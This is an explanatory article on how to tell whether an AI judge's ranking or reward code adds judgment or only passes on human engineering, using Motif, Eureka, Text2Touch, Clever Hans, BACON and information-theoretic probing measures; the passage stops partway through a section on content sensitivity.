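# How to tell whether an AI judge adds judgment or passes on human engineering

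## The question and the parts of a system trained by an AI judge

AI developers often use one model, called a *judge*, to evaluate the work of another. The judge is usually a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, before being used for particular tasks. It may output a score, a verdict or a choice between two alternatives, and a training program can turn any of these into a signal that a second system learns from. Most judges never observe the world directly. They work from captions, lists of variables, scoring rubrics or reference answers that people used their own judgment to prepare. So when the second system does well, the credit may belong to the judge, or to the people who decided what information the judge would receive.

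An experiment with the video game NetHack illustrates the difficulty. The player explores a dungeon, collects objects and fights monsters. On roughly 10% to 20% of screens, the game prints a short text message about what has just happened, such as a monster dying, the character starving or the character bumping into a wall. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which message in each pair was better. They converted the answers into a reward and trained a game-playing program on it. That program collected more points than one trained on the points themselves.

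Llama 2 was given only the messages that the game's designers had written for human players, with no view of the dungeon itself. It arguably supplied the judgment, since nothing in a message about a dead monster marks the death as good. But the designers arguably supplied it too, by choosing which events deserved a message. A program rewarded for every new message, whatever its content, might do nearly as well.

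### From the judge's choices to the agent's behaviour

The game-playing program is an *agent*, which receives observations of an environment and responds to each with an action. Its *policy* is the rule that gives a probability for each possible action, based on the observations so far. After each action, the agent receives a number called the *reward*. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that adjust the policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. NetHack's own points can serve as the reward. Motif adds an *intrinsic reward*, which comes from the training method rather than the game.

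Llama 2 does not hand out this reward during play. Klissarov and colleagues collected its choices beforehand, on messages from recorded games, and used them to fit a second and far smaller network, the reward model, which assigns a number $r$ to every message. The fit rests on a formula that links numbers to choices:

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that the judge picks message $a$ over message $b$. The formula gives 50% if $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are equal, and about 88% if $r(a)$ is larger by 2. Training adjusts the numbers so that the probabilities match Llama 2's recorded choices as closely as possible. Where Llama 2 declined to choose, training pulls the two numbers together. Researchers call this learning a reward from *pairwise preferences*. The method is attractive because picking the better of two events is often easier than working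 out how to bring either about.

The numbers go through one more stage before the agent receives them:

$$r_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{1}[r\ge\epsilon]\cdot\frac{r}{N^{\beta}}$$

A message whose score falls below the threshold $\epsilon$ gives the agent no reward. Above the threshold, the reward shrinks as $N$ grows, where $N$ is the number of times the message has already appeared in the current game and $\beta$ sets how steeply the reward falls. People designed both rules. The threshold reduces noise from Llama 2's mistakes, and the division by $N$ encourages the agent to seek varied events instead of fixating on one kind.

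The system is a chain of six parts, given here with their Motif examples: the world (the state of the dungeon), a human-built description of it (the game message), the judge (Llama 2), the processing of the judge's output (the reward model with its threshold and count), the agent (the game-playing program), and the measured result (the points). A text that stands in for the raw observation, as the game message does, is a *caption*. The agent receives the screen and the character's statistics along with the message, but the judge and the reward model receive only the message. Whatever the messages leave out therefore cannot affect the intrinsic reward, even if Llama 2 learned a lot about it in training.

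Researchers can measure what one part of a system contributes by running an *ablation*, in which they remove the part, run the system again and compare the results. An agent that learns from NetHack's points alone lacks Llama 2's choices, any reward tied to messages, the threshold and the count. Motif's advantage over that agent therefore reflects the combined effect of all these parts. Klissarov and colleagues ran separate ablations of the threshold and the count, which partly narrows down the source of the advantage. Isolating Llama 2's contribution would take an agent that keeps the messages and the processing but gets its rankings from a simpler source.

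### Where the credit can go

The trained agent's success can come from the judge, from human engineering, or from what the agent learned before the judge influenced it.

The judge contributes when it brings in knowledge that its input lacks. Mila, the Montreal research institute, gives the example of a key in *Motif*, its plain-language account of the work. A person who finds a key in an unfamiliar place already knows that it might open a door. A judge that ranks finding a key above finding a pebble has added a fact that neither caption contains.

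Human engineering contributes when a part of the input that people designed already marks what matters. Such a part, like a game message or an item in a grading rubric, is a *hand-engineered feature*. The judge is a *relay* if a simple rule applied to these features would have the same useful effect without a foundation model.

The agent's prior training matters little in Motif, where the agent learns the game by playing it. When the agent is a language model, prior training can matter a great deal, because the model may be able to solve many of the test problems before it receives any reward, which can make a poor reward look effective.

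One system can combine all of these. Mila reports that changing Llama 2's prompt to favour fighting raised the agent's kills by 150%, with no other change to the method. A rule that rewarded every new message could not have responded to that change, so Llama 2 was doing something that the rule could not. But people wrote the new prompt, and it could take effect only through the information about fighting in the game's messages.

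### Clever Hans

Psychologists faced the same problem in 1904 with a horse named Hans. Hans, who belonged to Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, and gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. Investigators found no deliberate trickery. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes the experiments that explained the horse's performance.

Pfungst gave the horse, Hans, some problems to which the questioner knew the answer and others to which he did not. Pfungst alternated the two kinds so that neither fatigue nor unfamiliar surroundings could explain a difference. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

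| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

So the answers came from the questioner, but it was still unclear how they reached Hans. Pfungst planned to rule out the senses one at a time, starting with sight. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, and 6% (two answers) in the 35 where he certainly could not. In 11 other trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen anything. Retellings sometimes confuse this experiment with the earlier one on whether the questioner knew the answer. For example, Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*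 gives the 89% and 6% as Hans's scores when von Osten did and did not know the answer.

A test that only partly removes a cue can make the cue look unnecessary. This happened in an earlier attempt with smaller blinders. They stuck out at an angle, and Hans strained to look past them. In 39 of the 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen anyone. Hans got 72% of those right, against 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely saw nothing. Von Osten counted the uncertain trials as blind ones, which gave Hans a score of about 53% without seeing anybody, so he seemed not to need his eyes.

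The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right count, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could get any response he liked by making these movements on purpose.

Hans could detect movements so small that onlookers missed them even when they watched Pfungst closely, but he could not do arithmetic. Von Osten's demonstrations failed to distinguish the two abilities because someone who knew the answer was always in view. The parallel with an AI judge is limited, since the questioner's head movements gave Hans the complete answer, whereas a game message gives a judge only part of what it needs for a ranking. A language model will therefore probably not show a gap as large as 98% against 8%.

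### BACON, the Structure-Mapping Engine and the reply

AI research had a version of this dispute long before language models. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that much traditional work started from representations that researchers had coded by hand, and so skipped *high-level perception*, making sense of complex data at a conceptual level. Their examples included BACON, which rediscovered scientific laws, and the Structure-Mapping Engine, which finds analogies.

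BACON's handling of Kepler's third law illustrates their objection. The law states that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. BACON's developers gave an early version of the program the distances and periods of three imaginary planets. Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that they admitted contriving these figures to fit the law exactly. The program combines columns of numbers. It tries the ratio of two columns when they rise together, and their product when one rises as the other falls. When a resulting column is constant, the program has found a law.

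| Planet | Distance $D$ | Period $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance $D$ and period $P$ rise together, so BACON tries $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. That rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies those two and finds that their product, $D^3/P^2$, is constant. BACON does carry out this search, but somebody had already removed all but the two relevant columns of data, whereas Kepler had many kinds of data in front of him. Chalmers and colleagues wrote, in a passage Harkness quotes in *Salient Sentence Summary*, that BACON works "only in a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data".

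The law of refraction is a worse case. When light passes from one medium into another, the sines of the two angles keep a fixed ratio, and BACON was given the sines. Heeffer checked what the historical data would have yielded. For centuries the standard source was Ptolemy's table, which lists the angles themselves. As the angle of incidence increases in steps of ten degrees, the angle of refraction from air into water grows by 7.5 degrees, then 7, then 6.5, and so on. A simple quadratic fits those figures perfectly but is the wrong law. A program that looks for regularities in data could well have stopped at that quadratic if it had been given Ptolemy's table.

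The Structure-Mapping Engine takes two descriptions, each a set of formal statements, and looks for the best way to pair their parts. Two statements about relations can normally pair only if they use the same relation, so the wording of the input matters. In the extracts Harkness gives, Chalmers and colleagues charge that the designers of the published examples built the descriptions at least partly with the desired analogies in mind.

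Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) defended the Structure-Mapping Engine in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They agreed that the outcome of a comparison depends crucially on the representation. The program even handles a ball's redness differently depending on whether it is written as a value of the ball's colour or as a property in its own right. But they noted that their inputs usually included irrelevant and misleading material, and that in several projects other programs had computed many of the descriptions. They also made the same criticism of Copycat, the rival program that Chalmers and colleagues favoured, which finds analogies between strings of letters. Copycat too starts from a ready-made symbolic description, and its designers hand-set the weights that govern which concepts may stand in for each other.

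That reply seems right but incomplete. Every learner starts from some representation, so if human influence on the input were enough to disqualify a result, every result would be disqualified. But inputs differ in how much of the answer they already contain.

A deeper disagreement was over whether the two contributions can be separated at all. Chalmers and colleagues held that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought even in principle, so one could not simply assume a "representation module" that does the perceiving. Forbus and colleagues replied that breathing and circulation also depend heavily on each other, yet physiologists still learn a lot by studying them as distinct systems. In a system like Motif, the separation is easy in practice, because an experimenter can replace Llama 2 and leave every message unchanged.

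Forbus and colleagues' defence also suggests asking whether the makers of any judge's input built it for some other purpose. NetHack's designers did, because they wrote the game's messages for human players. But they wrote them to tell players what had happened and often whether to worry about it, which is close to the ranking that Motif used Llama 2 to produce.

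## Listing the human choices that reach the judge

Before testing what a judge contributes, an investigator needs to list every point where a person's knowledge could have entered the system and note who made each choice. These choices are scattered across appendices, code and configuration files, and the main text of a paper usually covers only some of them. Most are ordinary engineering, and developers rarely hide them on purpose.

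| Where knowledge enters | What to look for | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation or caption | Events that somebody singled out, like NetHack's messages | Environment code, sample inputs |
| Variable names and source code | Names that imply a verdict, quantities computed in advance | Environment code |
| Hints in the prompt | Advice on strategy or on common mistakes | Full prompts, task descriptions |
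| Examples, rubrics and reference answers | Anything that shows what a right answer looks like | Prompt templates, dataset files |
| Filtering and scaling of the judge's output | Thresholds, added bonuses, counts like Motif's | Training code, tables of settings |
| Action set | Single actions that package a whole skill | Environment documentation |
| Metric that selects the best run | Who wrote it, and whether it also gives the final score | Evaluation code, appendix |
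| Unreported failures | Discarded prompts, tasks and runs | Repository history, uneven numbers of runs |

The effect of hints in a prompt is easy to underrate. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied ShinkaEvolve, a program that uses language models to improve code over many rounds. Its default prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners. ShinkaEvolve matched its earlier published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. These runs are too few to measure the gap, but they are enough reason to doubt comparisons between methods that use different prompts.

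The action set limits what a system can find. An agent with a ready-made "pick up" action, for example, never has to learn to grasp. When a program searches for mathematical results, the equivalent choice is the range of solutions it may consider. On one problem where lower is better, Gideoni and colleagues found that search alone improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they reformulated the problem by hand, all three of their search methods reached 0.3482.

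### How Eureka writes a reward

Eureka is a good system on which to practise the inventory, because its developers published their prompts and samples of the code they gave the model. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks, such as opening a cabinet or turning an object in a robotic hand. GPT-4 never watches the robot. It writes a short program that computes the reward at every step, so it acts as a judge that lays down its standards in advance. The loop works as follows:

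1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. GPT-4 receives this code, a task description and some general advice.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
4. A *fitness function*, written by people, scores each policy. The candidate with the best score survives.
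5. The system summarises the survivor's training in text, listing how each part of the reward and the fitness score changed over time. Ma and colleagues call this *reward reflection*.
6. GPT-4 reads the surviving code and the summary, and writes 16 revised candidates.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, allowing up to 400 candidates. They then trained five new policies on each final reward and averaged the results.

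For the task of turning an object in the hand, GPT-4 combined variables such as `object_rot`, `goal_rot` and `fingertip_pos`. One draft mistakenly rewarded the hand for keeping away from the object, because it added the raw distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. The loop gave GPT-4 a chance to correct this, and a revision replaced the distance with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer.

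Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The underlying score is

$$\frac{\text{Eureka}-\text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human}-\text{Sparse}|}$$

where each term is the fitness reached by training on one kind of reward, and "Sparse" means training on the fitness function itself. Where the human reward beats the sparse one, a score of 1 equals human performance. Because a few tasks gave extreme values, Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

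### What people supplied to Eureka

People's knowledge enters Eureka at most of the points in the table, even though Ma and colleagues describe it as free of task-specific prompts and reward templates. Their description is fair as a contrast with earlier systems.

The source code is the largest item. The name `fingertip_pos` shows what a set of numbers means, and the variable exists because a designer thought the fingertips mattered. The code for the running humanoid goes further by including `potentials`, which is minus the distance to a target divided by the length of a time step. Subtracting the previous value from the current one gives the robot's speed towards the target, which is essentially what the fitness function measures, so GPT-4 needed only that subtraction to write a good reward. It did not always do this, since the humanoid rewards printed in the appendix use forward velocity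 instead.

Some task descriptions contain advice on strategy. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' official wording where they could. In the description of passing an object between two hands, the object "must be thrown up and stays in the air". According to one of the door descriptions, pushing will not work and the hand has to catch the handle. The prompt's general advice applies to any task, but it still passes on the know-how of experienced reward designers. It includes putting parts of the reward through an exponential function, rescaling any part that is much larger than the others, and starting again if the success rate stays near zero.

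In one printed dialogue, GPT-4's reward for the humanoid takes inputs called `energy_cost_scale`, `joints_at_limit_cost_scale` and `death_cost`, none of which appears in the observation code printed for that robot. They probably came from a fuller prompt or from published code in GPT-4's training data, and either way a person had already decided which behaviours to penalise.

People also adjusted the reward after GPT-4 had written it. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Eureka added a fixed bonus for success to whatever GPT-4 produced. Eureka's published pseudocode omits this step.

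The action set contributes less human engineering. The policies control the robots through low-level commands, up to 52 numbers per step for a pair of hands, and must learn to grasp and throw on their own.

The fitness function picks the survivor in each round, feeds into the summary that GPT-4 reads, and provides the final score. For the cabinet, it checks whether the drawer has opened more than 0.39 units. That check is easy to write, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some goals, such as a stable gait, are hard to specify mathematically. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which replaces the metric with a vision-language model's preferences, points out that designing a metric may be no simpler than designing the reward.

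Some choices worked against Eureka. For example, Ma and colleagues kept reinforcement learning settings that had been tuned for the human rewards. The effect of the number of attempts is harder to judge. Eureka could try 400 candidates per task, against one human reward. But the human reward they print for pushing blocks contains many disabled lines of code, which suggests that its designers also tried many versions, though nobody recorded how many.

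### What Eureka's ablations tested

Ma and colleagues ran several ablations and related comparisons:

- **No reward reflection.** GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores. The average normalised score on the nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator's own set fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots.
- **No revision.** GPT-4 wrote 32 first attempts instead of two rounds of 16. The best of these did worse than the best after two rounds.
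- **A weaker model.** With GPT-3.5, performance fell but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of those nine tasks.
- **A human starting point.** On selected two-handed tasks, starting from the human reward beat both that reward and ordinary Eureka. In a kettle-pouring task, success rose from 11% with the human reward to 91% after revision.

Based on the last comparison, Ma and colleagues suggested that human designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at building rewards from them. If so, people and GPT-4 share the credit for Eureka's success, because people chose the variables and GPT-4 worked out how to combine them.

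A comparison with an older system, L2R, supports the second half of that account. L2R's language model could only fill in templates and call reward components that people had written. Ma and colleagues built those components from the human rewards where possible, yet L2R did far worse than Eureka on the complex tasks, so good components were evidently not enough. But because this version of L2R weighted all components equally, the comparison doesn't show how much of Eureka's advantage came from adjusting the weights, which a much simpler search could also do.

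All of these comparisons change the loop, the model or the starting reward. None removes or neutrally renames the helpful variables in the source code, strips out the general advice or replaces the fitness function. Ma and colleagues did test Eureka on a humanoid in a second simulator, where the observations form one unnamed array of 376 numbers, and it scored 7.68 against 5.92 for the human reward. But a long comment in that code explains what the numbers mean, so it gave Eureka the information that variable names would otherwise have provided.

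The most useful missing comparison is a search that uses no language model and combines the named variables at random, with the same fitness function and the same 400 attempts. The GPT-3.5 result makes this comparison more important, because a system that still works with a much weaker model may owe much of its performance to the components around the model. By contrast, in *MLREF* (2026), a newer system of the same kind, replacing the language model with the older GPT-4o reduced performance more than removing any of the system's other mechanisms, at least on the three tasks tested.

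### The dependence on source code

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object to two of Eureka's inputs. They call the fitness function a human-engineered "oracle", because Eureka can improve a reward but cannot define good performance on its own. They also argue that reading source code limits the method to simulators whose code is clear and available, and a real-world robot has no such code. Other systems share that dependence. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), for example, gives its model an outline of the environment with comments and variable types, plus a template for the reward.

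The human choices that reach the judge can change between versions of the same system. In the later release of Eureka that Cardenoso and Caarls examined, the humanoid's fitness function still uses `potentials`, but the observation code no longer contains it. A list of these choices therefore applies only to the version that produced the results.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran this release ten times on each of five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. They then tested each final reward with random seeds that the search had not used.

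| Task and measure | Default human reward | Eureka, average of ten | Eureka, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Quadcopter: distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Cart-pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 |

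The average run did worse than the human reward on all five tasks, while the best run did better on four, though sometimes by less than the noise. Picking the best run therefore makes a large difference to the apparent result. These figures do not overturn Eureka's original ones, which came from a stronger model and a different simulator. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute the cabinet failure to a gap between the task's objective and what the source code conveyed.

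Cardenoso and Caarls's own system, LEARN-Opt, reads a plain-language description instead of code and writes its own metrics. It matched or beat Eureka on most tasks. But they adapted those descriptions from public documentation and added information from the simulator's source code. They even specified in the cart-pole description that the pole is upright when its angle is zero. Human knowledge therefore still reached the model, but through the description, which is a separate entry in the inventory.

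Another LEARN-Opt experiment restored the human metrics, which comes close to the missing ablation of the fitness function. The ant's average speed on new seeds rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance from its goal fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The best runs improved much less, and the ant's best run got worse. The human metrics seem to have helped mainly by making good results more reliable.

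The candidate picked as the winner may also have scored best by luck. In *MLREF*'s ablations, only the complete system chose rewards during validation that remained the best at test on all three tasks.

### Text2Touch and the effect of the prompt

Field and colleagues adapted Eureka to a robotic hand with touch sensors, which had to rotate an object without dropping it. The simulator exposed more than 70 variables, and the original prompt often produced broken code. They tried listing every variable and its type in the prompt. They also tried supplying a success bonus and a penalty for ending an episode early, as variables that the model could scale. They generated 100 reward functions for each pairing of four prompts with five language models, or 2,000 in total. The table gives the share of episodes in which the hand completed more than one step of the rotation.

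| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Eureka prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With variable list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With bonus and penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| With both | 84% | 28% | 31% | 10% | 16% |

The same five models went from complete failure to some success because people changed the prompt. All five needed the bonus and penalty. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini also needed the variable list, which made no difference for Llama and DeepSeek. Testing one model with one prompt would not have shown these differences.

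Human-written code computes the success bonus, the decisive addition, from the positions of the object and the goal, so the model may be passing on a human verdict. It may also be adding judgment. According to Field and colleagues, the original method already added a bonus of fixed size, and the new prompt let the model set the size. Testing a reward made only of the bonus and penalty, with a few sizes chosen by hand, would help separate these explanations, but none of the four prompts provides that comparison.

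The variable `n_good_contacts` counts the fingertips touching the object within an approved range of angles, so people chose both the label "good" and the range. Field and colleagues chose the task description after finding that simpler wordings were unclear and more detailed ones introduced human bias. They also kept a human-designed sequence of rotation goals.

The models still made a real contribution by choosing a few relevant variables from more than 70, although people had defined all of them. Their best rewards used between 5 and 12 variables, compared with 66 in the human-written reward, and led to more rotations in simulation. On the real hand, the policy from DeepSeek's reward averaged 1.37 rotations, compared with 0.99 for the policy from the human-written reward.

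### Why the list cannot assign the credit

An inventory shows which human choices could deserve credit, but a choice can look important and have no effect. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward code for small grid worlds in which an agent fetches keys and opens doors. The code could read `event_text`, a plain-language description of what had just happened, much like a NetHack message. It would look important in any inventory, but removing it made no difference on one task and improved the results on another.

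A less conspicuous item, a list of common failures that people had written after studying earlier ones, mattered more. Wang and colleagues diagnosed what had gone wrong with a reward and asked the model to revise it, which raised success on one task to 97.6%, from 2.3% without any added reward. Using the fixed list instead, with no diagnosis of the particular run, recovered much of the benefit.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result. A language model was asked to write a program reproducing the rules of a small environment, and it got everything right in 36% of 50 attempts. Replacing the description of the environment with a neutral sentence cut this to 10%. Giving the program's classes generic names had no detectable effect, with 55% of 20 attempts correct. Class names are only one kind of name, so descriptive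 variable names like `fingertip_pos` could still have mattered a great deal to Eureka.

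## Defining what the judge adds

An investigator has to define a judge's contribution before measuring it. A judge that reads captions usually adds no information in the literal sense, even though adding information is the obvious way to define a contribution.

### The limit set by the caption

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* $I(S;C)$ is the average amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. Let $S$ be the state of the dungeon, $C$ the caption and $J$ the judge's output. If the judge sees the state only through the caption, then

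$$I(S;J)\le I(S;C)$$

Under the *data-processing inequality*, no processing of the caption can restore what the caption left out. If NetHack prints the same message whether a healthy or a dying character kills a newt, neither Llama 2 nor a much better model could tell the two events apart from that message.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this limit matters in practice. They asked three language-model judges to find errors in text that was supposed to agree with a source, both with and without access to the source. A judge's score is the average of the share of faulty items it flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. On one collection of texts, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not close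 the gap.

The scores without the source are slightly better than guessing, probably because a judge's general knowledge exposes some errors. The inequality assumes the caption is the only route from the state to the judge, but facts the judge learned in training are a second route. Kumar and colleagues call this route partial and unreliable.

But the inequality also applies to people. A NetHack expert who reads only the messages cannot know more about the dungeon than the messages reveal, but may still rank them very well. There are two reasons an expert or a judge can be useful without adding information about the state.

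A ranking depends on what is worth wanting as well as on facts about the dungeon. Llama 2 learned something about players' goals from human writing, which would let it rank a key above a pebble.

Information can also be present in a form that the next stage cannot use. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied an example in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Developers often fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train a language model on its scores. The added step can only lose information about those preferences, yet this method tends to beat training on them directly. It did so in their experiments on summarising, where both methods used the same data and the same starting model. The explanation that held up best in their tests is that recognising a good summary is easier to learn than writing one, so a reward model narrows the search.

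### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that reflects what an observer can do with its input. In their example, an encrypted message holds as much information in Shannon's sense about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but the message is useless to anyone with ordinary computing power.

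Their measure starts from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability to every possible value $y$ of the target. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

*Usable information*, which they call predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no input:

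$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information for anyone who can read but cannot break codes.

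People who design features create usable information too. A feature adds nothing new to the raw data, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, but it can make what is already there easier to use. The `potentials` variable in Eureka's humanoid code did this for GPT-4. The usable information in a judge's output may therefore have come from the features, and the quantity of interest is what the output adds for someone who already has them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the formula. With $F$ for the features,

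$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(J\to Y\mid F)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid F)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid F,J)$$

In an invented example, a game has two features, whether a door is shut and whether a monster is chasing the player. A shut door helps the player during a chase, but otherwise it only blocks the way.

| Door | Monster chasing | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Yes | Good |
| Shut | No | Bad |
| Open | Yes | Bad |
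| Open | No | Good |

Suppose the four cases are equally common, and $\mathcal{V}$ contains only predictors that give each input a weight and add up the weights. Neither feature favours "good" or "bad" on its own, so the best such predictor gives each label a 50% probability every time, and one bit of uncertainty remains. A judge that reads a description of the scene and is always right removes that bit, for a gain of 1. A judge that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, for a gain of 0.53.

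If $\mathcal{V}$ includes a lookup table with four rows, the features alone are enough to decide every case, and both judges' gains drop to zero. So whether a judge is a relay depends on which rules count as simple. An investigator should decide which rules qualify before seeing the results.

The formula also treats the best predictor in the family as already known, and doesn't count the labelled examples needed to find it. This is a serious omission for Motif. A table with one row per message could reproduce Llama 2's rankings exactly, which would make Llama 2's conditional gain zero, but a person would have to rank all the messages first. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, address this by measuring what a learner can extract after a given number of examples. Applied to a judge, their approach would show how many human labels a simple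 rule needs to match the judge. That number seems to describe Llama 2's contribution better than a gain of zero.

The estimated conditional gain is the difference in performance between a predictor that receives the features and the judge's output and one that receives the features and a blank. Scoring the judge and the features separately and subtracting can give the wrong answer, because a judge that recognises only the rare cases the features miss would score badly alone but still be a valuable addition. Hewitt and colleagues found this problem in RoBERTa, a language model. When they used separate scores, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the model's later layers, but with the conditional measure they found that only the information already available from the input layer was fading.

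### Control tasks

Even with these measures, a learning system that does well with a judge's output might have done well with almost anything in its place. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes the same problem with *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal numbers. When a probe succeeds, the language model may have represented parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task from its training labels.

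"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares each probe's accuracy on a grammatical task with its accuracy on a *control task*. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the grammatical task minus its accuracy on the control task.

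| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the second could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the language model.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the choice between a probe finding structure and learning the task is a false dichotomy. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, regardless of how it achieves that accuracy. They also pointed out that, by the data-processing inequality, a language model's representation of a sentence contains no more information than the sentence itself. Hewitt and colleagues replied that mutual information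 was therefore the wrong thing to estimate, since it does not measure the work the language model does to make a property accessible. This reply is convincing for judges, because people use a judge to do work they would otherwise have to do themselves.

Control tasks can mislead, because a high score on random labels does not prove that the probe did everything by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, still presents selectivity as the answer to the problem of probes doing the task by themselves.

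In Motif, the reward model and the agent play the role of the probe. The equivalent control would give every message a fixed random score and leave the threshold, the count and the training unchanged. If the agent still did well, Llama 2's preferences would explain little of that success. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models by training them on random rewards.

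### Predictive utility and content sensitivity

Random scores do more than take the judge's preferences away, because they put wrong ones in their place. A drop in performance could mean that the real preferences helped or that the random ones did harm. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, separated these effects for programs that make predictions from tables of data. Such programs often receive human knowledge along with the numbers, such as the names of the columns. Let $Q$ be performance, with higher values better. Then

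$$\text{Predictive utility}=Q_{\text{intended}}-Q_{\text{reference}}$$

$$\text{Content sensitivity}=Q_{\text{intended}}-Q_{\text{altered}}$$

The intended condition uses the real knowledge, the *altered condition* uses a wrong or scrambled version, and the *reference condition* does without it. Adding and subtracting $Q_{\text{reference}}$ links the two measures:

$$\text{Content sensitivity}=\text{Predictive utility}+(Q_{\text{reference}}-Q_{\text{altered}})$$

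The last term is the harm the alteration does. Content sensitivity can be large because the knowledge helps, because the alteration hurts, or for both reasons.

A reference condition must remove the component under test, preserve all other information and the format in which the model receives it, and use the same model and training procedure.

One of their cases is TabLLM, a language model that reads each row of a table as a list of column names and values. They shuffled the names among the columns in the altered condition and replaced them with generic labels such as "feature_001" in the reference condition. The scores are the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

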